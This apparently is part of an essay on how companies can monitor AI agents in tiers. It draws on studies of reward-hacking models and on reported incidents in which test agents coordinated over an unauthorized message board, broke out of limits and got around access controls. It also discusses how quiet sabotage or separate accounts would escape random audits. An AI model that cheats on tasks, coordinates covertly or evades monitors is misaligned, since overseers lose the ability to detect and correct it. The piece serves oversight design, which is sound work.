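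When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time it could, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%. Two models could therefore cheat equally often even though one is much more dangerous, so a company that finds frequent cheating also needs to test how the model behaves in other situations.

Both experiments show that a small fault can lead to a serious one, but they do not measure what share of cheating models in ordinary development have a wider problem. Betley and colleagues chose training examples that consistently deceived the user, and Anthropic taught its model the cheats before giving it tasks where they worked. As OpenAI points out, users also want some shortcuts, which makes it hard to treat every one as a warning.

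### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Safety engineers have argued about a similar question since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injured nobody. People often draw these figures as a pyramid and infer that preventing the harmless accidents at the bottom will also prevent major injuries at the top. On this view, an employer that cut the 300 harmless accidents to 150 could expect to halve its major injuries.

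Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, rejected that inference in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). He found no surviving records that could confirm Heinrich's ratios, and he argued that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. For example, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened after a tower overflowed with fuel. An independent panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, later found that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions well. Those rates, which count injuries such as slips and cuts, were almost no help in predicting an overflow.

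Minor accidents can still be useful as a warning. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, analyzed records from more than 25,000 mining establishments in the United States and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later. Careless management could cause both, even if most of the minor incidents could never have killed anyone.

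The two sides are easier to reconcile if small accidents predict large ones only when they share a cause. Overwriting a scratch file by mistake is probably weak evidence that an agent would commit sabotage. An agent that defeats a minor access control is more worrying, because it could use the same persistence and skill against an important one. A company should record which safeguard failed and why, instead of combining all small incidents into one total. It would still need to use judgment, because the cause is often unknown when the incident happens.

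### Random deep checks

A company can test its tiers by thoroughly investigating a random sample of low-tier work. Srivastava's R-BED proposal reserves part of the budget for such audits, and the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what they could reveal.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose there were 30,000 and 1,200 of them eventually used the message board. A random check of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one from those 1,200. METR's analysis cost $300 per transcript, so at that rate the check would have cost $30,000, very little compared with the damage.

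The timing would have mattered, though, because only about 50 agents had found the message board a few hours after the first message. A random check of 100 transcripts then would have had about a 15% chance of including one of those agents. If a single agent in 30,000 had been quietly sabotaging its work, the same check would have had a 0.3% chance of including it. Random checks therefore help mainly when a company has misjudged a whole category of work.

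The sample has to be random for this to work. If investigators choose transcripts that look suspicious, they learn mainly about the kinds of problem they already expect. The checks also have to be more thorough than the tier's normal monitoring, because a check that missed a problem once will probably miss it again.

### Comparing sessions and investigating near misses

Analysis across sessions can find patterns that a deep check of one transcript would miss, but a monitor cannot compare every session with every other. The 1,200 agents on the message board form about 719,000 pairs, and a million sessions form about 500 billion. It is more practical to group sessions that use the same account, file or outside address and examine each group. OpenAI's agents all left traces in one package service, so unusual activity there would have connected them. An attacker who uses separate accounts and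 avoids shared resources would be much harder to find.

Near misses are incidents in which a safeguard failed without causing serious harm. They are useful because they usually outnumber disasters, but counting them is only a starting point. METR has called for independent investigations into the root cause of AI misbehavior. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether the developer's fixes address the cause, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

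Few incidents will receive that much attention. METR's investigation of the break-in did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have gone further. A company could reserve full investigations for near misses in which an agent knowingly got around a control, and study a random sample of the rest in case its idea of what matters is wrong.

### Rules for moving between tiers

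Discovering misbehavior changes little if the system stays in its old tier. In June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in the test were communicating through an unauthorized channel, but the decision to continue was left to the staff on call. OpenAI has since begun writing severity-based rules for such cases. Its planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. Under rules like these, the unauthorized channel alone could have triggered a stricter response before anyone knew what the agents would do with it.

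OpenAI also plans to set thresholds during training. Depending on how serious the misbehavior is, staff would contain the model immediately, correct the problem while training continues, or correct it before the next run. The company intends to specify who can stop an activity and who must approve restarting it. Deciding this in advance should help, because the people running an experiment have the most to lose from stopping it.

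Moving a system up a tier should require less evidence than moving it down, because a few weeks of needless monitoring does relatively little harm. A single deliberate breach of a security boundary can justify the move up, even if it did no damage.

But a company also needs a way to move jobs back down. If false alarms pushed 2% of low-tier jobs into a higher tier each month and none ever returned, about 38% would have moved after two years. The company would again be closely scrutinizing a lot of harmless work, leaving reviewers less time for the cases that deserved it.

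A quiet period alone is weak grounds for monitoring a system less closely. Better evidence would be that the company has found the cause, that the model no longer attempts the same thing in tests it is unlikely to recognize as tests, and that the monitor catches planted examples. OpenAI did part of this with the long-running model by replaying the model's failures before restoring limited access under continued monitoring. After the break-in, OpenAI did not automatically restart even its lower-risk hacking tests, and it made each model's return depend on the particular work and the safeguards around it.
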